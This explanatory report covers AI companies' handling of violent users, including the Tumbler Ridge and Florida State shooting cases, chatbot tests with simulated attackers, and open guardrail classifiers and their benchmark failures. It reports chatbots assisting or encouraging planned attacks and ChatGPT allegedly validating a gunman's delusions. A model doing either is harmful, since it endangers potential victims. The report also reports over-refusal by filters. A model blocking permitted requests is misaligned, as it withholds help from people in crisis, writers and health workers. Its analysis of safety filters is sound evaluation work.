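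### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to Chiang's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026).

OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025. Her chats described scenes of gun violence over several days, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister that human reviewers had considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking the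 rules, but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that would justify a referral.

OpenAI staff seem to have disagreed about whether to contact the police. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by the law firm that represents the Raines, says that roughly a dozen staff reviewed the activity and some wanted to make the call. Who overruled them is in dispute. British Columbia, relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, alleges that Sam Altman and other leaders did, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that other plaintiffs blame the company's global affairs team and that OpenAI denies their claims. OpenAI has refused to give the provincial government the chats, according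 to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026), so outsiders can't yet judge whether the reviewers misread them.

Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. Closing an account stops the product from helping that user, but if the user returns unrecognised, the company cannot connect the new account to the history that made it suspicious. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

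O'Leary's letter of 26 February describes looser criteria for telling the police, which allow for the possibility that a user is dangerous without ever mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it had closed in June under these criteria. She also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds for automated flags.

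OpenAI had begun refining the criteria "several months" before the letter, so the looser criteria may well predate the attack. If they do, rechecking accounts already closed for violence could have led to a referral in time. O'Leary doesn't mention such a recheck, though it would take far less work than screening everyone again.

Seven families of victims have sued OpenAI in California, and 30 students and staff followed in September. The province sued later that month, seeking damages and a court order to change how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence.

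### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the steps between a suspicious message and a call to the police. The last column shows what happened to Van Rootselaar's account, which OpenAI judged under an earlier version of the rules.

| Step | Standard | Van Rootselaar's account |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Signs of a possible rule violation or harmful activity | Flagged |
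| Human review | Whether the user broke the rules or may carry out violence, given the surrounding conversation and past behaviour | Reviewed |
| Account closure | An offence that warrants a ban, such as using ChatGPT to help commit violence | Closed |
| In-depth investigation | Signs of "potentially serious, real-world harm", assessed against unpublished criteria | About a dozen staff reportedly discussed the case |
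| Police referral | An "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | No referral |

Reporting a user requires OpenAI to predict what the person will do, while a ban only requires it to establish what the person wrote. Reporting is also the more serious step, but it has weaker safeguards. Banned users learn of the decision and can appeal, but OpenAI doesn't say that it tells people it has reported them.

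Its competitors don't either, according to *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026), which compared 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. OpenAI was the only company to state that people decide on referrals, and the only one to limit them to imminent risks to life or physical safety. Anthropic also allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property. Google and xAI reserve the right to disclose information for safety reasons without naming the police as a recipient. OpenAI's limit is uncertain, because its privacy policy allows broader sharing with governments and the company hasn't said which document prevails.

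No company appears to have published how many users it reports to the police or how often it is wrong, and OpenAI hasn't published how many accounts reach each step. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the June decision was a rare lapse or a predictable result of a threshold that spares many harmless people a police visit.

OpenAI requires valid legal process when the police ask for a user's data, unless it believes there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. If the company contacts the police without being asked, it decides to do so before any judge or officer has examined the evidence.

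### Why "credible and imminent" is hard to judge

Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after OpenAI closed her account. An attack eight months away isn't imminent in any ordinary sense, so reviewers would have had no grounds to report her even if they had known the date. Requiring imminence makes sense for an emergency call, where the police have minutes to act, but much less sense for a conversation, because a plan may take a year to form.

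The looser criteria only partly solve this. They let OpenAI infer imminent danger from a conversation that mentions no date, but the danger must still be imminent. If the company would now refer the June account, it must be interpreting "imminent" broadly, and users can't tell how broadly.

Credibility is hard to judge because a reviewer has little except the text. They can't hear the user's tone or find out whether there is a gun in the house. A description of a shooting may come from a novelist or from someone with a plan, and the latter has more reason to leave out names and dates. The surrounding conversation helps, but the reviewer may not see most of it if the user has opened a new account.

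Experts disagree about much milder cases. The Christchurch Call Foundation, set up after the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand, has tested how 11 chatbots respond to people drawn to violent extremism. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) reports that, according to foundation adviser Mackenzie Rice, the judges assessing the conversations differed over where the risk began. The foundation therefore failed a chatbot on a conversation when a majority of judges did. A majority vote is fine for a benchmark, but it is an uncomfortable basis for deciding to send police to someone's home.

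### What a looser standard would cost

In September 2026 police in Florida arrested a woman who had written to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic had detected the messages and contacted the authorities, and she is charged with making written threats. She says she was using Claude as a diary, according to a Cybernews report that Cheon and colleagues cite. The arrest alone doesn't show whether Anthropic prevented an attack or reported a private outburst. Some laws on threats are also written for threats that another person receives or could see, so it is unclear whether writing to a chatbot is enough to break them.

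If OpenAI wrongly reported one in a million of ChatGPT's billion weekly users, the police would make about 1,000 needless visits a week. Planned attacks are much rarer than suicidal crises, so the base-rate problem from the first section is worse here. OpenAI has said that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. That concern is fair, but it is weaker when several trained reviewers thought an account dangerous.

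People who expect to be reported may also stop confiding violent thoughts, even if they would have accepted help. The evidence for this is indirect. Views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance, but looking something up is very different from telling a chatbot that you want to hurt someone.

Cheon and colleagues would normally require both an imminent danger and an identifiable target. They would allow an exception when the conversation shows concrete preparations, such as obtaining a weapon, and a person has confirmed that the user intends an attack and could realistically carry it out. This seems better than loosening the requirements generally, because a reviewer can look for concrete preparations. But the exception might not have caught Van Rootselaar, because press reports describe violent scenarios in the chats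 but no preparations.

A company can also act without calling the police, by warning the user, suggesting counselling, or alerting a parent. ChatGPT could not yet alert parents in June 2025.

### Florida State University

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. JBizNews' *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged ChatGPT Role in Florida State University Mass Shooting* reports that Phoenix Ikner, a student then aged 20, has pleaded not guilty to murder and that prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say ChatGPT advised him on weapons and on when and where to attack.

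Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was one of those killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Her lawyers allege that the chatbot "befriended" Ikner and encouraged his delusions, according to Tampa Free Press' *Family Sues OpenAI Over Florida State Shooting, Claiming ChatGPT Helped Plan Massacre*. They also allege that OpenAI was negligent in building a product that would not push back harder, Orlando Weekly reported. The claim is partly that the chatbot was too agreeable, the same fault as in the April 2025 update, and partly about the information it gave.

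OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says ChatGPT provided publicly available information, according to KSL's *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for helping plan a school shooting*. In September 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi has since told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company.

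The strength of OpenAI's answer depends on how clearly the messages showed the user's purpose. If they looked like unrelated questions about guns and a campus, a filter would have had little to flag and the company would have had nothing to report. If the purpose was clear, the model should have refused, even if the facts were available elsewhere.

The two cases also raise the question of what it means for a company to know something. In Joshi's case, ChatGPT processed every message, but perhaps nobody at OpenAI read any of them. In the Tumbler Ridge case, people did review the account, so those plaintiffs seem better placed to show that the company knew. Joshi's case seems stronger on what the chatbot contributed, if the prosecutors' account is right.

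Florida has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, separate from its civil suit, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026). Kveglis (2026) reported in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* that on 28 September the state's attorney general asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures. A halt would not by itself change how the existing models answer.

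### Do chatbots discourage violence or assist it?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten chatbots and published the results in March 2026. Testers using accounts posing as 13-year-old boys first signalled an interest in violence, then asked questions that would help someone plan an attack on a school, a politician, a party or a synagogue. Gizmodo reported that they collected 720 answers. The results below come from Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* and from a blog's copy of the key findings, *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*.

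| Chatbot | Answers to a would-be attacker |
|---|---|
| Claude | Refused to help in 68%, discouraged violence in 76% |
| Snapchat My AI | Refused to help in 54% |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek | Helped in more than half, occasionally discouraged violence |
| Gemini, Copilot, Replika | Helped in more than half |
| Character.AI | Helped in more than half, encouraged violence in seven answers |
| Meta AI | Helped in 97% |
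| Perplexity | Helped in 100% |

Claude discouraged violence more often than it refused, so in at least 8% of its answers it discouraged violence without refusing. Discouragement may matter more than refusal, since a user can often find the facts elsewhere but may have nobody else arguing against the plan. Character.AI instead urged users on, which no other chatbot did so explicitly.

If the testers divided the answers equally, each chatbot gave 72. With that many answers, chance could explain the gap between Claude's refusal rate and My AI's, but not the gap between either of them and Perplexity. The published findings also include no results for harmless questions, such as a student asking about the history of school shootings, so a chatbot that refused to discuss violence at all would have come top. Meta, Google and OpenAI said they had since made fixes or released newer models, according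 to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

A Canadian audit supports the finding that products differ widely. For *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) held long conversations with four chatbots in May and June, covering seven kinds of harm named in Canada's online safety law. About a third of their attempts produced harmful content. When they put the same request to all four, Gemini supplied the content, Claude refused every version, ChatGPT fell in between, and Meta's product blocked the conversation before it started.

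Meta's result is surprising given its 97% in the CCDH test. The audit used different requests, and Meta may have changed its product in the meantime. Steel and colleagues trace Meta's protection to a classifier in the product, whereas Claude's is in the model itself. That difference matters to outside developers, who can access a model without the safeguards of the company's own app.

In another benchmark, the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models and found that about a third of their answers gave a would-be attacker usable help, according to its press release *AI Terrorism Blind Spot*.

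All these tests used invented attackers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines real conversations, including 82 messages in which people voiced violent thoughts about others. The chatbot validated the user's feelings in response to 59.6% of them, which can be harmless, but it encouraged or facilitated violence in response to 17%. That is only about 14 messages, from people whose conversations had already gone badly wrong, so the rate can't be applied to ordinary users. Still, the finding shows that the kind of encouragement alleged in the Florida case can happen outside a test.

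### Should AI companies have a duty to warn?

US law lets a company report an emergency but does not generally require it to. California holds therapists to a stricter rule. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the state's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The state's current statute covers serious threats that a patient has communicated against a reasonably identifiable victim. Federal health-privacy rules permit disclosure to prevent a serious and imminent threat but do not require it.

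Cheon and colleagues describe Lior's proposal to give AI companies a narrow duty of this kind, applied case by case. The main argument for it is that the company may be the only one who knows about a user's plan. People tell chatbots things they hide from their families, and companies profit from products that encourage them to do so. A legal duty would also mean that the decision was no longer the company's alone. If the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are right that executives were protecting OpenAI's image, leaving the decision to them was a mistake.

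But a therapist has professional training, knows the patient and can ask another question before deciding. An AI company has to judge from transcripts, and it has a great many users. If it could lose a lawsuit for staying silent but never for a mistaken report, it would report far too often. Something similar has happened with child sexual abuse material, which US platforms must report when they find it. A Stanford study that Cheon and colleagues cite found that the reports had quality problems and overloaded the police.

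It is also hard to decide what should trigger the duty. A company could reduce its liability by reading less if the duty covered only what staff had read, but covering everything the software had processed would force companies to search every private conversation for signs of danger. Limiting the duty to cases that staff have reviewed seems less harmful, provided the law also sets a minimum level of review.

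Copying the therapists' rule might not have changed the outcome at Tumbler Ridge. California's statute requires an identifiable victim, and nobody has reported that Van Rootselaar named one in the chats OpenAI reviewed. A law written to cover her case would probably have to drop that requirement and include dangers that were still months away. But limiting the rule to identifiable victims and near-term dangers does the most to keep the police away from people who only wrote something frightening.

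## Open guardrail models: what they catch, miss and wrongly block

Open guardrail models are filters that companies publish for others to download and run. Outsiders can therefore test them, which they can't do with the automated OpenAI system whose flag began the Tumbler Ridge case. Well-known ones include Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. A small company that builds a chatbot on another company's language model may rely on one of these as its only filter.

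### From a list of harms to a verdict

A guardrail model is usually a language model, often a small one, that developers have retrained to label text rather than chat. They start with a list of harms for it to detect. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), for example, lists nine categories, including violence, non-violent crime, and suicide and self-harm.

Qwen3Guard's self-harm category covers content that advocates self-harm, directly encourages it or details methods. Read literally, this definition excludes a message that only says the user wants to die. Qwen3Guard is also meant to flag messages that raise potentially harmful topics, so it may catch this one, but a company that wants to show such users a helpline should check that it does.

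The developers then collect labelled examples. Qwen Team used 1.19 million, some labelled by people and others generated by language models. To stop the filter from judging by sentence structure, the team paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". Chatbots with safety training rarely write harmful answers, so the team used a model without that training to generate them. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, which agreed well with human labels on a small sample but still contained errors.

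Only 89 of the roughly 10,200 prompts used to train the first Llama Guard concerned self-harm, according to Zhang and Ren's *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (2025).

The trained model writes its verdict as a few words, such as "unsafe" and the name of a category. A developer who wants a score can use the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible verdicts:

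score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe)).

The developer can then set a threshold, as with any other classifier. But Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Poly-Guard* that there is no clear evidence that these probabilities are calibrated, so a score of 0.8 may not mean that 80% of messages with that score are harmful.

Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", for text that some products would allow and others would not. To find examples, the Qwen Team trained a strict model and a loose one by varying the mix of safe and unsafe text, then marked a text as controversial when the two models gave different verdicts. A company can count these cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Another version of Qwen3Guard is slightly less accurate but checks an answer word by word as the chatbot writes it, so it can interrupt a harmful answer before the user has read all of it.

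### A policy supplied at run time

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard learn their rules mainly from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier is never given the written policy and has to infer it from what the labelled texts have in common. If a company changes its rules, it must label new examples and retrain the classifier.

gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy together with the text. It reasons about how the rules apply, then gives a verdict, and the developer can read the reasoning. A mental-health app could therefore write one rule for encouragement of self-harm and another for users who disclose suicidal thoughts, and respond differently to each. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies of this kind for products that teenagers use.

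The drawback is that results now depend on how well the policy is written. OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better, and that reasoning about every message takes time and computing power.

### Why the rankings disagree

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, who all work for the AI company Domyn, tested 14 models on 79,331 English texts in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (2026). The table shows seven of these models. Its false alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

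| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Detection rate, self-harm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B), strict | 84% | 46% | 98% |
| Nemotron Safety (8B), NVIDIA | 77% | 31% | 93% |
| WildGuard (7B), Allen Institute for AI | 74% | 33% | 96% |
| Granite Guardian (8B) | 69% | 25% | 93% |
| ShieldGemma (2B), Google | 45% | 12% | 96% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 33% | 11% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 25% | 7% | 61% |

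(The figures in brackets are sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers that make up a model.)

Harsh and colleagues rank the models by detection rate, which puts Qwen3Guard first, but it also flagged almost half of the harmless texts. When they counted its "controversial" label as safe, its false alarm rate fell to 7%, but its detection rate fell to 47%, which would have moved it from first place to tenth.

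The self-harm column is less reassuring than it looks. Its texts came from a collection in which every text was harmful, so a filter that flagged every mention of suicide would have scored 100%.

gpt-oss-safeguard came second to last in this test and first in another. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, compared guardrail models using F1, which combines precision and detection rate:

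F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

At its lowest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-safeguard averaged 90.5 out of 100, compared with 74.6 for Llama Guard 3. Capital One, the bank that employs Kazemi Rad and colleagues, developed AdaGuard, a rival model that scored 90.3.

The two tests disagree partly because they define harm differently. About 73% of Domyn's harmful texts were web snippets that software had rated as toxic, and many were probably rude but not dangerous. gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 9% of the profanity. Capital One's tests relied more on harmful requests and on harmless requests that resemble them. A company choosing a filter for a companion app would learn little about suicide risk from either average.

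Developers' own results also need checking. Qwen Team reports an average F1 of 90.0 for its largest Qwen3Guard on seven sets of English prompts, ahead of every rival, but it calculated that average using whichever mode scored better on each set. With one mode throughout, the average is about 86, just below the 87.0 of its rival PolyGuard. A company using the filter would have to choose a mode before knowing which messages would arrive.

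Results also vary by subject. Kang and colleagues, who work at universities and the security company Virtue AI, tested 19 guardrails on rules from eight fields. Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 62 on messaging platforms but 5 on rules from the EU's AI Act. On European data-protection rules, Llama Guard 2 scored 64, version 3 scored 33 and version 4 scored 6. A company that upgrades its filter should therefore retest it. Most of the guardrails were more likely to miss harm than to raise false alarms. That suits products where smooth conversation is the priority better than it suits products used by people in crisis.

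Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that there is no common standard for testing guardrail models. The benchmarking firm ran its own comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models tested, but says it did the analysis independently.

### Holding out whole datasets

Good benchmark scores can also mislead because real users' messages can differ from the examples used to train and test a classifier, a problem called distribution shift. Developers often split each collection of examples into a training part and a test part. The classifier has not seen the test examples, but it has seen thousands of others from the same source, with the same format and similar phrasing.

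Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this inflates the results. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, gathered 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The texts included harmful requests, attempts to manipulate AI systems, and ordinary questions and emails. The classifiers were simple statistical models that read a language model's internal activity as it processed each text.

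Fomin first tested the classifiers in the usual way, on unseen texts from the datasets used to train them. For the second test, Fomin merged two very similar datasets, then trained a classifier on all the datasets except one and tested it on the one left out. This was repeated for each dataset in turn.

The results use AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

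AUC = P(score of malicious text > score of harmless text).

AUC measures how well a classifier's scores separate malicious text from harmless text, regardless of the threshold. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. With Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model, AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 on held-out datasets, a difference of 8.4 percentage points. When one harmless text was paired with one malicious text, the classifier gave the harmless one the higher score in about 0.4% of pairs in the usual test and 8.8% on held-out datasets. With three other language models, the gap in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

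Datasets varied widely around the average. For the six that came with their own test sets, leaving the dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 points. One of the six consisted of harmless emails from the energy company Enron. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of them when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it had not. A company that relied on the usual test, where training and test emails come from the same source, would therefore greatly underestimate false alarms on emails from a new source.

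Fomin's classifiers are simpler than Llama Guard, and the datasets were mostly about attacks, not suicide, so the 8.4 points can't be subtracted from another filter's score. But any developer who trains and tests on the same sources can make the same mistake.

There is some evidence that guardrail models do worse on new prompts than on public ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) found that Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones, while that of a version of Granite Guardian fell by only 6.5 points. Only 145 of the prompts were new.

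### The shortcuts the classifiers had learned

Eleven of Fomin's datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A classifier that can tell a text comes from the Enron collection can therefore label it correctly without learning anything about harm. A separate classifier identified the source dataset correctly 96.6% of the time.

To see what the classifiers relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features, each ideally representing one concept. The classifier gives each feature a weight. A weight that reflects real signs of malice should stay about the same when one dataset is left out of training. Fomin therefore calculated, for each feature,

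retention = lowest value of (weight without one dataset / weight with all datasets).

Fomin counted 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights as shortcuts because their retention was below 0.5. Eight mainly identified which dataset a text came from, through clues such as email layout or code patterns. The other six appeared more often in malicious texts, but their link with malice depended on which datasets were in the training data. One kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing.

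The number of shortcuts depends on the cut-off. With a retention limit of 0.3, 14% of the top features count as shortcuts, and with a limit of 0.7, 56% do. The 14 shortcuts do not explain the whole gap, because removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. The remaining features seem to carry much of the same information.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight and removing the signals that identified a dataset. The best improved the held-out results by 0.7 points, and the worst reduced them by 1.75. Signs of a text's source seem to overlap with signs of malice, so removing the first makes malice harder to detect. For now, a developer can measure the problem by testing the filter on whole datasets held out of training, and then collect examples from the product where it will be used.

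### A self-harm detector leaves Reddit

Zhang and Ren, at IBM, describe a self-harm filter with the same problem. They trained it on Reddit posts, taking all the positive examples from SuicideWatch, a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and all the negative ones from a forum for teenagers. Each label therefore had a single source, as in the datasets from which Fomin's classifiers learned their shortcuts.

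On 4,000 unseen Reddit posts, the detector caught 96.0% of the self-harm posts and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the others, with a precision of 98.1%. Zhang and Ren then ran it on 20,000 texts from IBM's internal chatbot logs, made up of users' messages and the chatbot's answers. Five people had labelled each text, and only unanimous labels counted. On these texts, the detector caught 36.0% of the self-harm cases, and its precision fell to 30.2%.

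Zhang and Ren describe the detector as almost unusable because of its false refusals, but their numbers suggest two separate problems. The first is that self-harm was so rare in the logs that most of the detector's flags were wrong. The published percentages imply that only 89 of the 20,000 texts concerned self-harm. At that rate, if the detector had worked exactly as well as it did on Reddit, only about 20% of its flags would have been correct. Its false alarm rate on the logs was 0.37%, which was lower than on Reddit. The second problem is that the move away from Reddit made the detector miss 57 of the 89 real cases.

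They tested two explanations for the failure. The first was that language models write differently from people. To test this, they had another model paraphrase the Reddit test posts and ran the detector again. Detection fell from 96.0% to 69.9%, while the false alarm rate hardly changed. A similarity measure suggested that over 98% of the paraphrases kept the original meaning. However, one published example omits the sentences in which the writer describes feeling alone, and the detector misses the shortened version, so some of the drop may come from missing content rather than machine-like style.

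The second explanation was that people discuss far more topics with a chatbot than the two Reddit forums cover. A detector trained only on despairing posts and teenagers' everyday posts has little basis for judging a question about software. Zhang and Ren ran the original detector on the logs, had people check the texts it flagged, and used a varied selection of its false alarms as new training examples. One new version was trained with these as a third, neutral category alongside the two kinds of Reddit post. Another dropped the teenagers' posts and used the false alarms as its only negative examples.

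| Detector | Real cases caught, out of 89 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 | 74 | 30% |
| Retrained with three categories | 83 | 18 | 82% |
| Retrained with two categories | 85 | 28 | 75% |

(The counts follow from the published percentages.)

The remedy reduced both kinds of error, which a different threshold could not have done. It also required little labelling, because people labelled only the texts that the first detector flagged. But the new training examples came from the same logs as the test, so part of the improvement may be the kind of inflation that Fomin found. Finding out would require a test on another company's chatbot.

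### What a wrongful block costs

A filter can score well on some safety tests by flagging too much. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark that covers several kinds of media, a small general model scored 80.3 for safety but only 11.7 on a test of over-sensitivity. It caught much of the harm by flagging content too readily, including a great deal that was harmless. XSTest, one of the datasets in Artificial Analysis' comparison, is better at exposing over-flagging because it includes 250 safe prompts with words common in dangerous requests, along with 200 unsafe prompts.

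Over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests, does the most damage to people seeking help. Someone who tells a chatbot about a suicide attempt from years ago may use the same words as someone in danger now. Sword Health's paper *MindGuard* argues that general filters treat both alike, so they interrupt therapeutic conversations or miss real crises. Sword Health has an interest in this argument because it made MindGuard, a filter for mental-health conversations. Refusing to respond when someone seeks help withholds that help and, like ending the chat, may teach them to avoid the subject.

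The harm to writers is milder but frequent. If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of messages on dark subjects, a novelist who sends 100 messages while working on a chapter about suicide has an 87% chance of being blocked at least once. The novelist can use another tool, but a product that regularly blocks such messages is of little use for fiction about abuse, war or mental illness.

Health workers often have to ask about alarming subjects. A nurse who asks how to talk to a patient after an overdose needs the answer during the shift, and a filter that blocks the question may delay care. *ExpGuard* finds that existing filters are weaker on medical, legal and financial texts full of technical terms. It focuses mainly on harmful texts that filters miss, but a filter that handles technical terms poorly may well block harmless texts too.

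A company can show a helpline instead of blocking, and it can also write exceptions into a policy supplied to the filter at run time. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for its tests allows sensitive topics in education, news, fiction and prevention. The drawback of such exceptions is that the filter must then distinguish, from the text alone, between genuine fiction and a harmful request presented as fiction.

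### Other languages and longer conversations

Alibaba says Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but about 94% of its training examples are in 13 of them. Qwen Team produced much of the material in other languages by translation. Translated examples may miss the indirect ways people talk about suicide in their own language. For many of the 119, the filter must rely largely on the underlying model's earlier training.

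Published scores do not show a large general drop in performance outside English. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which presents another guardrail model, gives the largest Qwen3Guard in loose mode an F1 of 89.4 in English, 82.7 in Chinese and 86.7 in a group of less common languages. Llama Guard 4 scores about 63 in both English and that group. However, a group average can hide a language in which the filter barely works.

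There is less evidence for gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes results in 14 languages, but from a test of general knowledge rather than of labelling harmful text. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 85.3% of questions correctly in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. A model that understands Yoruba less well will probably misjudge more messages in it, but these scores don't show how many more.

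*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven automated judges on a Chinese-language benchmark of 37,660 answers from four language models. The benchmark comes mainly from researchers at the Chinese technology company iFLYTEK and a related security firm. It labels the chatbot's answer instead of the question, which is useful here because a chatbot may respond well to a harmful question or badly to an innocent one. No judge had both the highest detection rate and the lowest false alarm rate on answers to disguised questions.

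Long conversations are a larger gap in the evidence. Kang and colleagues found that guardrails did better on conversations than on single requests, but the conversations in their test gradually revealed what the user wanted, which gave the filter more evidence. A case like Adam Raine's is much harder, because the filter may have to connect an ambiguous photograph with something the user disclosed months earlier. Harsh and colleagues and Artificial Analysis both tested only prompts, and Artificial Analysis said future benchmarks should cover longer conversations. A high score in either comparison is therefore almost no evidence that a guardrail can detect a risk that becomes clear only over weeks.

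### Specialised filters or general models?

A company can also skip the specialised filter and ask a general language model whether a message is harmful. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the two approaches in early 2025. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that leading general models, told only to classify a prompt as "harmful or benign", did better overall than the specialised products. Some of those products were built only to detect manipulation, so the test was hard for them, but Llama Guard also did worse than the general models on plain harmful requests.

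A model may classify a prompt as harmful when asked separately, yet still answer it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses contradicted its own classifications on about 30% of the prompts, and Mistral Large's did on more than half. In some of these cases, the model refused a harmless prompt. In the others, a second call to the same model to check the prompt could have stopped an answer that its training did not prevent.

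Newer results also favour general models, with some exceptions. Two of the top three models in *Omni-UBench* are general ones. The best has a balanced score of 91.9, compared with 86.0 for the best specialised filter. Capital One's comparison shows how accuracy and speed trade off:

| Model | Type | Average F1 | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Specialised, fixed policy | 74.6 | 0.8 |
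| WildGuard (7B) | Specialised, fixed policy | 78.7 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | General | 90.3 | 3.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B), low reasoning | Specialised, policy at run time | 90.5 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss (20B) | General | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B), high reasoning | Specialised, policy at run time | 82.0 | 63.0 |

Google's Gemma 4, which was not specially trained as a filter, almost matched gpt-oss-safeguard in half the time. When gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning setting was raised from lowest to highest, its score fell by more than eight points and each request took almost eight times as long.

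Special training seems to help a model follow unfamiliar rules. In an OpenAI test, models had to apply several policies to each text and got credit only if every verdict was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model OpenAI built it from. GPT-5, a much stronger general model, scored 43.2% in its reasoning mode. OpenAI's internal tool did best at 52.2%, but still got at least one verdict wrong on almost half of the texts.

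A specialised filter can also outperform a general model on the task it was trained for. In Fomin's study, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests with a false alarm rate of 3.0%. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model used as a judge, caught 85.8% with a false alarm rate of 4.4%. On another kind of text, the general model's detection rate ranged from 11% to 93% depending on the wording of its instructions, and the wording with the highest rate raised far too many false alarms to be usable. A company that uses a general model as a judge therefore has to test the model's instructions as carefully as it would test a classifier.

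A filter delays every message it screens, and the great majority are harmless. Specialised filters are getting faster, and general models can't easily match them. *RealGuard* (2026) reports a filter that needs 57 milliseconds per request, compared with 792 for an older one that writes out its reasoning. The faster filter also has a slightly higher F1 on users' requests.

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model fits on a single H100, a powerful data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. A small company can afford one chip, but a service with hundreds of millions of users would need many. In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning.

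OpenAI limits that delay by combining the two approaches. A small, fast classifier picks out messages that might involve self-harm, and a slower reasoning model reviews only those. Suppose a company ran Llama Guard 3 on every message and sent 2% of them to gpt-oss-safeguard at its lowest setting. At the speeds Capital One measured, the average check would take about one second instead of eight.

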